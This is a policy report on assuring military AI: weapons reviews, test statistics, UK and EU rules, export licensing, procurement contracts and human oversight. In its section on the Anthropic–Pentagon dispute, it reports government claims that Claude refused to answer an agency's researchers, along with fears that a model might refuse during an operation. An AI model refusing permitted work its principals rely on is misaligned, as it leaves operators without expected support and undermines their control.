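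The duty to take precautions applies later, when officers plan and carry out an attack. An officer who relies on software to verify a target needs to know when the software is reliable, and only earlier testing can show that. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well in other conditions. The reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of these limits. The commander would still have to decide at the time of an attack whether the expected civilian harm was excessive.

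AI makes such reviews harder. Developers often cannot explain why a model gives the right answers, so good test results may be partly luck. The training data may be biased or partly artificial, a system that keeps learning may change after the tests, and an enemy may mislead it. Buchan argues that technical experts must satisfy the lawyers on these points. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defensive use or stable environments, require constant human control, or keep it off the battlefield.

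### Whether decision-support systems need a weapons review

Additional Protocol I does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Lawyers generally understand a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks. Software that recommends targets injures nobody by itself, so a government might conclude that such software does not need to be reviewed.

One argument for including software in weapons reviews is that it may be an integral part of a weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, hold that a review of a missile system must consider its targeting sensor. Buchan applies the same reasoning to Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, because an unbroken chain leads from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. The argument does not cover most decision-support systems, because their recommendations pass through an officer, and often several offices, before an attack.

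The better view is that software that helps identify targets can be a means of warfare. Many lawyers now use that term for equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. On this reading, Buchan would require a review of Israel's Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures as targets, even though officers make the final decision. He would not require a review of software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

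The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so this argument is weaker there. EU member states have all accepted a treaty that expressly covers means of warfare, so they would find it harder to justify not reviewing software that selects targets.

A broad reading, however, would require lawyers to review every weather forecast, translation tool and database that can influence an attack, leaving them less time for the most dangerous systems. Buchan's distinction between targeting and mapping is also hard to apply in some cases. For example, a map that shows which buildings people live in becomes part of targeting once an officer uses it to estimate civilian deaths. A workable norm could require a weapons review for any system whose errors could lead directly to an attack on someone whom the army would otherwise have spared.

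The reviewer must also decide what counts as normal or expected use of the system, because Article 36 concerns such use and does not require lawyers to consider every possible misuse. If an army plans to give one officer hundreds of recommendations a day, that pace is part of the expected use. A reviewer who assumed that the officer would study each recommendation carefully would not be assessing the use the army intended.

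### From requirements to an accepted risk

A weapons review assesses whether a system is lawful, but not how well it works. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), the TAID white paper, proposes a process for the technical checks. It is not binding, and the agency presents it as material for defence ministries and industry to consider. Staff of Airbus, Thales, MBDA and Indra helped write it, as did officials from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries.

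The ministry first writes a technical specification stating the properties it requires. The white paper defines 45 such properties, among them accuracy, robustness, traceability and controllability, which includes meaningful human control. A ministry can measure accuracy fairly directly, but properties such as responsibility and sovereignty are much harder to test.

Next, the ministry should complete a technical risk assessment before the critical design review, when a customer normally decides whether a detailed design is ready to build. This timing is sensible because developers can still change the sensors, the data or the limits on use without rebuilding a finished product. For each risk, developers add a safeguard to the design and choose a measure of whether it works. Testers then apply that measure when the ministry decides whether to accept the system. Someone must understand and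 accept the residual risk, which is the danger that remains despite the safeguards.

The European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) lists risks and, for each one, the possible damage, the relevant properties and ways to reduce the risk. One risk is that the data do not resemble the real world, for instance because the developers collected them in daylight and the army will also fight at night. The system may then perform poorly or unpredictably in the field. To reduce this risk, the annex recommends collecting more varied data, filling gaps with artificial images, testing with blurred or darkened pictures, and detecting unfamiliar inputs once the system is in use.

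Suppose software on a fighter aircraft misses 12 of every 100 missile batteries at night. The developers add night images to the training data, and new tests show three misses per 100. The residual risk is those three misses and what they could lead to, such as the loss of an aircraft and its crew. The air force could accept that risk, ask for more work or forbid using the software at night.

The example also shows why one risk rating is not enough. Missing a battery endangers the air force's own crew, while a false alarm may kill a civilian lorry driver. The white paper describes the assessment mainly as a way to evaluate effects on a system's tactical and operational capability, although the annex also covers harm to people. A binding norm should require a separate entry for harm to civilians, so that improved military performance cannot hide it.

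### The W-shaped development lifecycle

Engineers often draw the development of a complex system as a V. The left side goes from general requirements down to detailed design, and the right side goes back up from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. The white paper adopts a W-shaped version from civil aviation, which adds steps for the data and the model. It applies to the "AI constituent", meaning the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Testers have to check these together, because even an accurate model will fail if the input software crops the image wrongly.

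The first half of the W takes place on development computers and the second half on the equipment the army will use. The table shows the steps for a system that learns from data.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| System engineering | Military needs and existing standards | System requirements, an overall design, and analyses of safety, security and human performance |
| AI requirements | System requirements and a description of the operating environment | Detailed requirements, the conditions in which the AI must work, and its logical design |
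| Data management | Those requirements and conditions | Separate data for training, validation and independent testing |
| Model design | Training and validation data | A trained model, made smaller if necessary |
| Checks on development computers | The model, its supporting software and the test data | Evidence of stability, robustness and performance on new inputs |
| Physical design | The logical design and the limits of the equipment | A division into hardware and software, with the connections between them |
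| Building and checking the parts | The physical design and the model | Working parts tested on the real equipment |
| Integration | The tested parts | A complete AI constituent with evidence that it works in the larger system |

Checks outside the laboratory matter because a model can behave differently there. To fit a large model onto a small computer in a drone, engineers may remove some of its connections or store its numbers less precisely, and either change can alter borderline decisions. The drone's camera may also vibrate or produce coarser images than those in the training data.

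The white paper calls the description of the system's working conditions the operational design domain. A description as broad as "Europe, all weather" gives testers little basis for choosing trials. A more useful one would specify the altitude, light, season, camera type and kinds of target, so that a commander could see when the test results no longer applied.

### How much testing is enough

Suppose an army wants to show that its software mistakes fewer than 1 per cent of civilian lorries for missile launchers. Testers show it images of *n* civilian lorries and it makes no mistakes. If the true error rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of one correct answer would be 0.99, and the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*. To claim an error rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the testers need that chance to be less than 5 per cent:

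0.99ⁿ < 0.05

n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To show with 95 per cent confidence that software has an error rate below 1 per cent, armed forces need 299 trials without an error. The 95 per cent means that software with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the software is good.

If errors occur, testers need more trials to support the same claim. They should set the permitted number of errors in advance, because continuing to test until the figures look good would make the result too favourable.

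| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Errors in the test | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 1 per cent | 0 | 299 |
| Error rate below 1 per cent | 1 | 473 |
| Error rate below 1 per cent | 2 | 628 |
| Error rate below 0.1 per cent | 0 | 2,995 |

The test can also reject good software. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent is well within the limit, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. An army that wants to avoid rejecting such systems needs a longer test that allows a few errors.

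Even a system that passes its tests can produce mostly false alarms. If it examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers and the rest civilian, and misclassifies 1 per cent of each kind, it will correctly flag about 50 launchers and wrongly flag about 100 civilian vehicles. Two out of three alarms will be false. An officer who knew only that the software was "99 per cent accurate" could badly misjudge what an alarm meant. The army should measure false alarms and missed targets separately, and estimate how common real targets will be.

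The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred frames from one video of the same lorry are much closer to one trial than to 300. If the images came from ten separate encounters, each counted as one trial, ten successes would show only that the error rate was below about 26 per cent. The annex warns of a related problem, leakage, in which testers collect the test data in the same way as the training data and so overestimate the system's accuracy.

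A test result applies only to conditions like those in the test. If software is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time on open roads but 20 per cent of the time in woodland, a test on open roads will usually make it look excellent. Once a tenth of the vehicles are in woodland, the overall error rate rises to about 2.5 per cent, even though the software is unchanged. If the army intends to rely on the 1 per cent limit in four different conditions, it needs at least 299 successful trials in each, or 1,196 in total.

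### The British procedure

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also called JSP 936, is an example of a European defence ministry turning such checks into instructions. The public version dates from November 2024, and it was still the ministry's governing directive on AI when CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) examined British procurement. JSP 936 covers weapons, decision-support tools, logistics planning and some personnel software, among other uses. It therefore applies to a British targeting system whether or not lawyers regard that system as a means of warfare.

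A project team must define the conditions in which its AI is meant to work and assess the ethical risks at the start. It must identify everyone the system could affect, including civilians and the targets of military action. The team then rates the residual risk by combining the likelihood and severity of harm, and the rating determines who may approve the system.

| Residual ethical risk | Who considers approval |
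|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The armed service or other organisation responsible, which may delegate the decision |

This is more precise than the white paper, in which unspecified "stakeholders" accept the residual risk. But residual risk is the danger that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so a team that overestimates its safeguards can send a dangerous system to a more junior approver. AI that contributes to the use of force receives special attention, yet its referral to the ministry's central AI policy unit depends on the risk rating. A stricter rule would send every system that helps select human targets to a senior official, whatever its rating.

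The directive relies on testing because it may be impossible to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system. Projects must keep separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification by a separate team. They must test the system throughout its intended conditions, including unusual cases at their limits, and show that it behaves safely outside them. The required confidence depends on the risk, and the directive does not set a number of trials. That flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers both personnel software and weapons, but each project should have to publish or record its own confidence target before testing starts.

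JSP 936 also distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. A project that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the additional risk. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still unfinished. Projects must nevertheless reject AI where the problems of assuring it create too much risk, and must safely halt a system that is causing severe harm.

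Most evidence of how the directive works in practice comes from the UK Ministry of Defence itself. Its report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) states that 17 defence organisations had appointed a senior officer responsible for AI, and that implementation was at a "formative stage". In their statements, all these officers said that more qualified staff were needed. The ministry also concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but outsiders cannot test this conclusion because the report gives no case in which a check stopped or changed a system.

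In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published a handbook that explains how developers and suppliers should apply the policy throughout a system's life, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies an AI ethics tool for ministry project teams, states that the ethical risk assessment toolkit in Part 2 of JSP 936 is not currently available to the public. Outsiders can therefore see which ratings lead to which approver, but not the full method for assigning ratings.

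CSIS, an American think tank, finds that British defence purchasing has become faster, but many of these checks are still poorly connected to it. Since April 2026, software and AI have had a three-month route to a contract, whereas contracts above £20 million previously took an average of six and a half years. The ministry has also begun testing models in realistic conditions at its AI Model Arena, but the arena has not been made permanent, and there is no defined process for using its results to monitor systems in service.

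### What should trigger a new check

Once a system enters service, JSP 936 requires units to check at an appropriate rate that it still performs acceptably and is still operating in its approved conditions. A unit could check performance by regularly comparing the software's outputs with what its soldiers later establish. That will be difficult after an airstrike if nobody can safely reach the site, and a lack of reported errors would then be weak evidence that the software made none.

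In the TAID white paper's example of how quickly conditions can change, an enemy covers its missile batteries with vegetation overnight. The software has learned to treat vegetation as background, so the next morning it no longer detects the batteries. The air force wants to retrain it before the next mission, but repeating the whole development cycle would take too long. The white paper calls for new approaches, worked out with the authorities that certify military systems. It leaves open the exact compromise between safety and military need.

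Retraining creates a new model, so the old model's 299 successful trials do not prove that the new one is safe. A model that learns to find launchers under branches may start to flag farm lorries parked beneath trees. It may also lose an earlier ability, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. JSP 936 therefore requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. An automated system could repeat the old tests overnight because the images already exist.

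The new behaviour is harder to test. If the air force has photographs of only 12 camouflaged batteries, and the software recognises all of them, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 22 per cent of such batteries. Artificial images allow more trials, but they help only as far as they resemble the enemy's actual camouflage. The air force might still reasonably use the new model to warn its pilots, since a cautious pilot loses little from a false alarm, but using it to choose targets would need much stronger evidence.

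Repeated retraining also raises the chance that a version passes by luck. Suppose developers produce 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1 per cent, and give each one 299 fresh trials. Each version has only a 5 per cent chance of completing its trials without an error, but the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. If the developers report only that version's result, the test will look far more convincing than it is. An independent team should count the versions tested and hold back some data for the final one.

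Lawyers disagree about when a technical update requires a new weapons review. Australia plans to extend reviews of autonomous weapon systems across their whole life. Buchan considers continuous review unnecessary and would require a new review only if the system changed materially or the state's obligations under international law changed. For example, software that defends a state's own networks would need a new review if engineers enabled it to attack an enemy's networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not.

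Retraining falls between these examples because the software keeps the same purpose but may make different mistakes. CSIS suggests treating retraining on new data as routine if operating conditions stay the same, and treating a new design, new conditions or a different level of risk as material. This is a sensible starting point for technical approval, but a better test for the legal review is whether the update undermines a fact the lawyers relied on. If they approved a system because it rarely mistook civilian vehicles for military ones, the army should measure that error again after every retraining and return to the lawyers if it has risen above the agreed limit. The army can consider how to save time through staged approval and automatic checks only after it has set such limits.

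### Who checks the reviewers

Few states are known to conduct weapons reviews. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2016) put the number between 15 and 20 of the 174 states then party to Additional Protocol I, and named Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden among them. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) put it at fewer than 20. Buchan repeated that figure in 2026 but took it from the 2019 article, so it does not show whether practice has changed since.

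The most detailed comparison of national review procedures is also several years old. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states, using their answers to a questionnaire. Seven of the nine are European, and four of those are now EU members (Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden). Other states may conduct reviews in secret, since governments often classify them, but if a state hides even the existence of its procedure, its allies and the public have no reason to believe it has one.

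The campaign organisation Article 36 (2016), which takes its name from the provision, points out that there is no international oversight of the reviews and no agreed standard for conducting them. States do not have to share their reviews. In another paper, Article 36 argues that national reviews may also be too narrow for autonomous weapon systems, because the main concern is a general loss of human control over force, not the legality of one product. It would prefer states to negotiate common limits.

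Independence is a practical problem because the ministry that wants a system, pays for it and faces criticism if it is late also decides whether it is lawful. Even an honest reviewer may hesitate to reject a project after years of spending. Article 36 does not require a standing committee, and a single official can carry out the review. JSP 936 has part of the same weakness because the senior officers who vouch for each organisation's use of AI belong to that organisation.

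National review still has advantages. A ministry's own lawyers can see secret test results and know how its forces intend to fight, while an international inspector might not. They can also impose conditions while the design can still change. This work would still be needed under common limits, because somebody would have to establish whether a particular system complied with them.

States could make their reviews more credible without publishing military secrets. The ICRC asks them to share how they conduct reviews, though not necessarily the results. According to its commentary on the Protocol, quoted in its online casebook, other parties can already ask about a state's internal procedures. A European norm could go further and require every member state to publish its procedure, separate the reviewers from the purchasing office, and let the independent office that would review rights assessments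 also examine a sample of completed weapons reviews. That office could check whether the testers had covered the intended conditions, whether the lawyers had seen the error rates, and whether anyone had repeated the work after the model changed.

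## Duties of suppliers, funders and exporters

The company that built a model usually knows more than the armed forces about its training data, its earlier versions and the conditions in which it fails. Military checks therefore depend partly on what suppliers do and disclose. Public bodies that fund military AI or license its export can also demand precautions before a system reaches the battlefield.

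### What due diligence means for a company

The most widely accepted standard for companies is the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. According to the summary in EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1760*, companies should identify, prevent and mitigate the harm they do to human rights, and account for how they address it. The principles also expect companies to track whether their measures work and to help put right any harm they have caused. They extend to harm that a customer does with a company's product.

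Suppose a company sells a model that finds missile launchers in drone footage. To identify possible harm, it would ask who could die if the model made a mistake, such as the driver of a lorry similar in size and shape to a launcher. It would also ask where the army buying the model expects to fight and whether that army has attacked civilians before. To prevent harm, the company could add images of local farm vehicles to the training data, make the software display its uncertainty, or limit the sale to conditions it had tested. If the army had a record of deliberately attacking civilians, better software would not prevent the harm, and the company should refuse the sale.

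Tracking is harder because the army controls the evidence. The company needs to know how often the model flagged a civilian lorry, but mission footage may be secret. The army could give company staff with security clearance a sample of the errors, or at least tell the company how many there were. The company would then report known weaknesses to all its military customers and publish a more general account of its checks.

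A company's duty to provide remedy depends on its part in the harm. If it hid a fault that led to a family's death, under the principles it should provide compensation or help provide it. If the army ignored a clear warning, the army bears the main responsibility, but the company should still use any influence it has to prevent a repetition.

Companies also have a legal reason to make these checks. Mondaq's *Business and Human Rights in the Defense Sector* reports lawsuits against defence companies over munitions and equipment that customers later used against civilians. It recommends adding human rights checks to the systems that companies already use to detect bribery and sanctions breaches. That would save work, but those systems screen customers and would not test the AI model itself.

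### How far the EU's due diligence directive reaches

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) turns part of this standard into binding law for large companies, requiring them to look for human rights and environmental harm and to act on what they find. A 2025 amendment postponed these duties, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) postponed them again, to 26 July 2029.

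The 2026 amendment also limited the directive to far fewer companies. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It covers non-EU companies if their turnover within the EU is above €1.5 billion. Groups as large as Airbus and Thales meet these thresholds, but a start-up that makes targeting software will not.

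Defence companies have no general exemption. What matters more is which activities the directive covers.

| Activity | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A large company designs and trains a model | Yes, as part of its own operations |
| Another firm labels the training images or makes the camera | Yes, as part of production |
| A distributor stores or transports the product for the company | Yes, but for export-controlled products only until a state authorises the export |
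| An army uses the product | No |

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the application of the sustainable finance framework* (2025) explains the directive's limit for defence by pointing to export authorisation. But an army's use of a product would be outside the directive even if the product never left the country, because after a sale the directive covers only distribution, transport and storage on the company's behalf. Workers who label training images for a military AI system therefore have more protection under the directive than people harmed when an army uses that system.

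A lawyer could try to narrow this gap by arguing that design is part of the company's own operations. If engineers knew that their model misclassified ambulances as military vehicles and released it anyway, the resulting deaths might count as harm from those operations. The argument is plausible, but no court can test it under the directive before 2029. Victims will also have to sue under national law, because the 2026 amendment removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability. Regulators will be able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

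Neither the Guiding Principles nor the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are also voluntary, have this gap. The Commission encourages investors to count a company's compliance with export controls towards meeting both standards. Compliance is relevant evidence of how a company chooses its customers, but it provides almost no evidence of how often a model misidentifies a civilian as a soldier.

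Member states may still adopt stricter due diligence rules for specific products, services or situations, so a national law on target-recognition software should be possible. A law covering the whole defence industry would be legally riskier, because a recital to the 2026 amendment excludes national rules on due diligence "in an entire sector".

### The European Defence Fund's rule on autonomous weapons

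Funders can act earlier than regulators because they decide whether a project starts. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) gives the European Defence Fund about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027 and sets the conditions for receiving it. Article 10(6) bars support for any product that international law prohibits, and adds a binding rule on autonomous weapons whose effect depends on a few phrases.

| Words in Article 10(6) | Effect |
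|---|---|
| "lethal autonomous weapons" | Software that only recommends targets is outside the ban |
| "without the possibility for meaningful human control" | People must be able to exercise control, but the rule does not require them to use it every time |
| "over selection and engagement decisions" | Control must cover both the choice of a target and the attack |
| "when carrying out strikes against humans" | A weapon that attacks only radars or vehicles is outside the ban, even if people may be inside or nearby |
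| "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes" | The Fund may still pay for these |

The regulation defines neither lethal autonomous weapons nor meaningful human control, but its drafting history gives some guidance. According to Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, the Commission first mentioned these weapons only in a recital, and Parliament put them into the binding text. Parliament's first version would have excluded weapons "without meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking individual targets. The final text added "the possibility for" and the reference to humans, which both weakened the exclusion. A drone with a manual mode could arguably qualify for funding even if its users intended to leave it in automatic mode.

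All 27 governments voted for the regulation, including some that had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks. Turek reasonably concludes that those governments can no longer easily dismiss the term as unworkable in law. Turek also suggests that the rule proves existing international law inadequate, but this is less clear, because legislators may just have been unwilling to pay for such weapons, whether or not they were lawful.

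Companies applying for a grant go through an ethics procedure before they sign the agreement. They first assess their own project. The Commission then screens the proposal with the help of independent experts, who should include specialists in defence ethics, and sends proposals with serious ethical issues to a fuller assessment. It must reject a project it finds ethically unacceptable. If it accepts a sensitive project, the grant agreement must set out the conditions for carrying out the work.

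This procedure does cover decision-support systems. The guidelines Turek quotes include questions for applicants about how people will keep meaningful control over "the most important aspects of the decision-making process" and how applicants will make the AI's role clear to the people it affects. The second question suits AI used in hiring better than AI used to plan attacks. For weapons, applicants must identify the autonomous functions and consider whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate.

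These are useful questions, but the Commission asks them when the system may exist only as a plan, and the companies answering them want the funding. Turek recommended that the Fund's officials explain publicly how they apply the control test. A few anonymised examples of projects they had rejected or changed would show whether the screening has any effect.

The rule also applies only to what the Fund pays for, so a government can use its own budget to develop a weapon that Article 10(6) excludes. It can also later build navigation software from an EU-funded project into such a weapon. The regulation expressly leaves arms exports to the member states. Companies must notify the Commission before transferring ownership of a project's results to most countries outside the EU, and must repay the grant if the transfer harms European security interests. This condition does not protect civilians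 in the country that receives the technology.

### Export controls

National authorities decide whether a company may export military AI. For military equipment and technology, they must apply the licensing criteria in a binding EU Common Position. According to the Commission's notice, these include respect for human rights in the receiving country and regional peace. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a state must also refuse a transfer if it knows the buyer would use the arms for genocide, attacks on civilians or other war crimes.

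A separate EU regulation covers dual-use products, based on a list that the EU last updated in November 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *EU updates dual-use control list*). Some unlisted products also need a licence, for example if they are meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A general image-recognition model sold to a friendly army may fall outside these controls, even if the army later trains it to find targets.

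EU member states rarely refuse export licences, at least for surveillance products. Council of the EU figures show that they received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, most for systems that intercept telecommunications. They granted 293 authorisations and refused 13, about 4 per cent of the cases they decided. The low refusal rate does not prove that the checks were weak, since companies may avoid applying when they expect a refusal. The figures also do not cover targeting software.

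An export licence usually depends on the buyer's promise about how it will use the product. The buyer makes this promise in an end-user certificate, which may also forbid it to pass the product on. The Council of the EU's *User’s Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* also covers checks after shipment. Inspectors can count missiles in a warehouse, but a count would not show whether a buyer had copied a model. The supplier could tie the software to particular computers, which would make copying harder but not impossible.

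Updates also complicate licensing. Suppose an authority licenses software that recognises tanks, and the supplier later sends a version that recognises individual people. The risk to civilians is now very different, although the customer and the product name are the same. Licences for military AI should therefore specify the permitted functions and require a new application when an update adds a function that affects whom or what an army can attack. An update that only stops the software crashing should not require a new application.

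Arms transfers inside the EU are becoming easier. In June 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed on two general licences that every member state would have to offer, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and Parliament strike deal to boost EU defence industry and readiness*. One would cover transfers between certified suppliers and recipients, and the other transfers within European industrial partnerships. The Good Lobby's *The EU Defence Omnibus is now law* (2026) warns that the wider reform could weaken democratic oversight of arms transfers. For AI, the effect would depend heavily on which country exports the finished system. If a French company's model went into a drone assembled elsewhere, the authority in the country of assembly might be the only one to examine the final customer closely.

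### What a purchase contract could require

Contracts can cover much of what the directive omits, because an army can refuse to buy from a company that will not accept its terms. The most basic clause would require the company to document its product. For the launcher-recognition model, the documentation would include the sources of the training images, the conditions in which the company tested the model, its rates of false alarms and missed targets, and every serious failure the company knew about.

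An audit clause would let the army check those claims. Army testers, or independent experts with security clearance, could examine the model and the test records on the company's premises, which would reduce the risk to trade secrets. The main contractor must secure the same access from its subcontractors, or it may promise an audit of a component that it cannot examine.

The army should receive advance notice of each update, a description of the changes and a copy of the new version to test. Because the results of earlier tests may not apply to the new version, the army should decide when to install it and be able to return to the old one. Urgent security patches could follow a faster procedure if they left the model unchanged. The contract should also require the company to report serious faults that other customers discover, and to deposit a copy of the software with a third party in case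 the company goes bankrupt.

Contract terms give civilians only limited protection. The army can waive a clause when it is in a hurry, and a civilian harmed by the system usually cannot enforce a contract between the army and its supplier. A small country may also lack the bargaining power to obtain an audit from a very large technology company. Several countries buying together would have more bargaining power.

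### Whether suppliers should limit military use

Suppliers can also use contracts to restrict how customers use their products. In July 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but the two later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation let it bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the military.

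The government's case is mainly about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents behind it. Claude would not answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic maintained that one possible operation would breach its terms of use. Officials feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a broader objection in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which many defence contractors do. Those restrictions are wider than the two assurances Anthropic sought in the negotiations.

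Anthropic argued that the law required malicious intent, which the government had not found, and that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. It also disputed that immediate designation was the only reasonable option. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had resolved the refusals cited in court, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment.

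The courts have so far ruled differently on the two designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the difference largely to the wording of the laws. The law in the California case concerns risks from an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person". The Washington majority found that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

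On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). The designation upheld in Washington remains in force.

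These rulings concern American procurement law and do not settle whether a supplier should set limits. The case for limits is strongest when they reflect what the supplier knows about its product. If a company's tests show that a model cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, forbidding its use in a fully autonomous weapon is like an aircraft manufacturer setting a maximum load. The same model might do domestic surveillance very well, so a ban on that use rests instead on the company's responsibility for human rights and its freedom to decide what work it will support.

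The strongest argument against such limits is that companies are less accountable than governments. Voters can remove a government, and courts can review its actions, but neither can normally choose a company's policy on war. An army that used models from five suppliers might also have to follow five sets of restrictions, each of which a new chief executive could change. And a company's refusal may achieve little if a competitor accepts the same contract without conditions.

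A supplier should be free to offer a product with limits, and an army should be free to reject it. Both sides should agree on specific limits before delivery and keep them fixed for the length of the contract. They also need a procedure for deciding whether a planned operation is allowed. A contractual ban is usually safer than training the model to refuse, because officers can read the ban in advance but may discover a refusal only in the middle of an operation. If the supplier trains its model to refuse certain tasks, the army must be able to test when it refuses.

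European funding rules could conflict with limits set by American suppliers. The European Defence Fund does not support an upgrade to an existing product if a non-EU country (with some exceptions), or a company based there, has imposed a restriction that would prevent the work. A consortium planning to build on an American model would therefore have to check the supplier's terms before applying. This condition protects Europe's freedom to act, and it would apply even if the restriction protected civilians.

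### The cost to small firms and the reaction of investors

Small companies have a reasonable complaint about fixed costs. If documentation and testing cost €300,000, a start-up with annual revenue of €2 million would spend 15 per cent of its revenue on them, while a group with revenue of €1.5 billion would spend 0.02 per cent. Strict rules could therefore leave armies dependent on a few large suppliers, which would also be harder to audit.

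The due diligence directive does not apply directly to small firms, but their large customers may pass its demands on to them. Under the 2026 amendment, a large company may ask a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it is necessary and the company cannot reasonably obtain it elsewhere. This limit may help little with a specialised AI model, because often only the start-up knows how it trained the model. Armies could help more by paying for the tests, supplying suitable images and accepting the same documents from a firm each time it bids. Agence Europe's *‘Defence Omnibus’* reports that negotiators agreed in May 2026 to cut the administrative requirements for small firms in the EU's own Defence Fund.

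The evidence that due diligence drives investors away is weaker. According to the Commission's notice, some funds exclude any company that earns more than a set share of its revenue from defence, which particularly hurts small firms that cannot easily move into civilian markets. But the notice gives no figures for investors withdrawing because of due diligence. EU sustainable finance rules do not require these exclusions either, since they single out only anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. A fund that rejects every defence company does so however good a particular company's checks are. Better checks might even help a firm persuade investors who decide case by case.

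Public lenders are also becoming more willing to finance defence. Mondaq's *EU Defence Readiness Omnibus* reports that the European Investment Bank allows up to €3 billion in defence-related loans, including €1 billion for dual-use infrastructure.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a supplier can lose business by refusing a military customer's terms and still attract investors. The company says that its exclusion from military contracts cost it billions of dollars in business, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Anthropic has a vast civilian market, and a start-up with one defence ministry as its only customer could go bankrupt after the same refusal.

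## What human oversight would require in practice

Testing, legal review and contract terms mostly take effect before an operation starts. During the operation, the remaining safeguard is usually a person who can question what the system recommends or does. Almost every European proposal calls for human oversight, but few specify what that person must know, how much time they need, or what should happen when they think the system is wrong.

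### Where the person stands

Engineers describe a person's role by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output and acts on it. Küsters and Conradie use four positions from a classification by the engineers Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber.

| Position | What the person does | Military example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each output before anyone acts on it | An officer approves each target that software recommends | A high volume can turn approval into a routine |
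| On the loop | Watches the system and can stop it | A crew supervises a gun that fires at incoming drones | The crew may notice an error too late |
| Over the loop | Gives the system a task and corrects its later behaviour | A commander sends a drone to search for launchers and changes its instructions after the flight | The correction comes after any harm |
| Along the loop | Steps in only when the system refers an exception | An uncrewed lorry calls a driver when it cannot identify an obstacle | The system may not recognise that it needs help |

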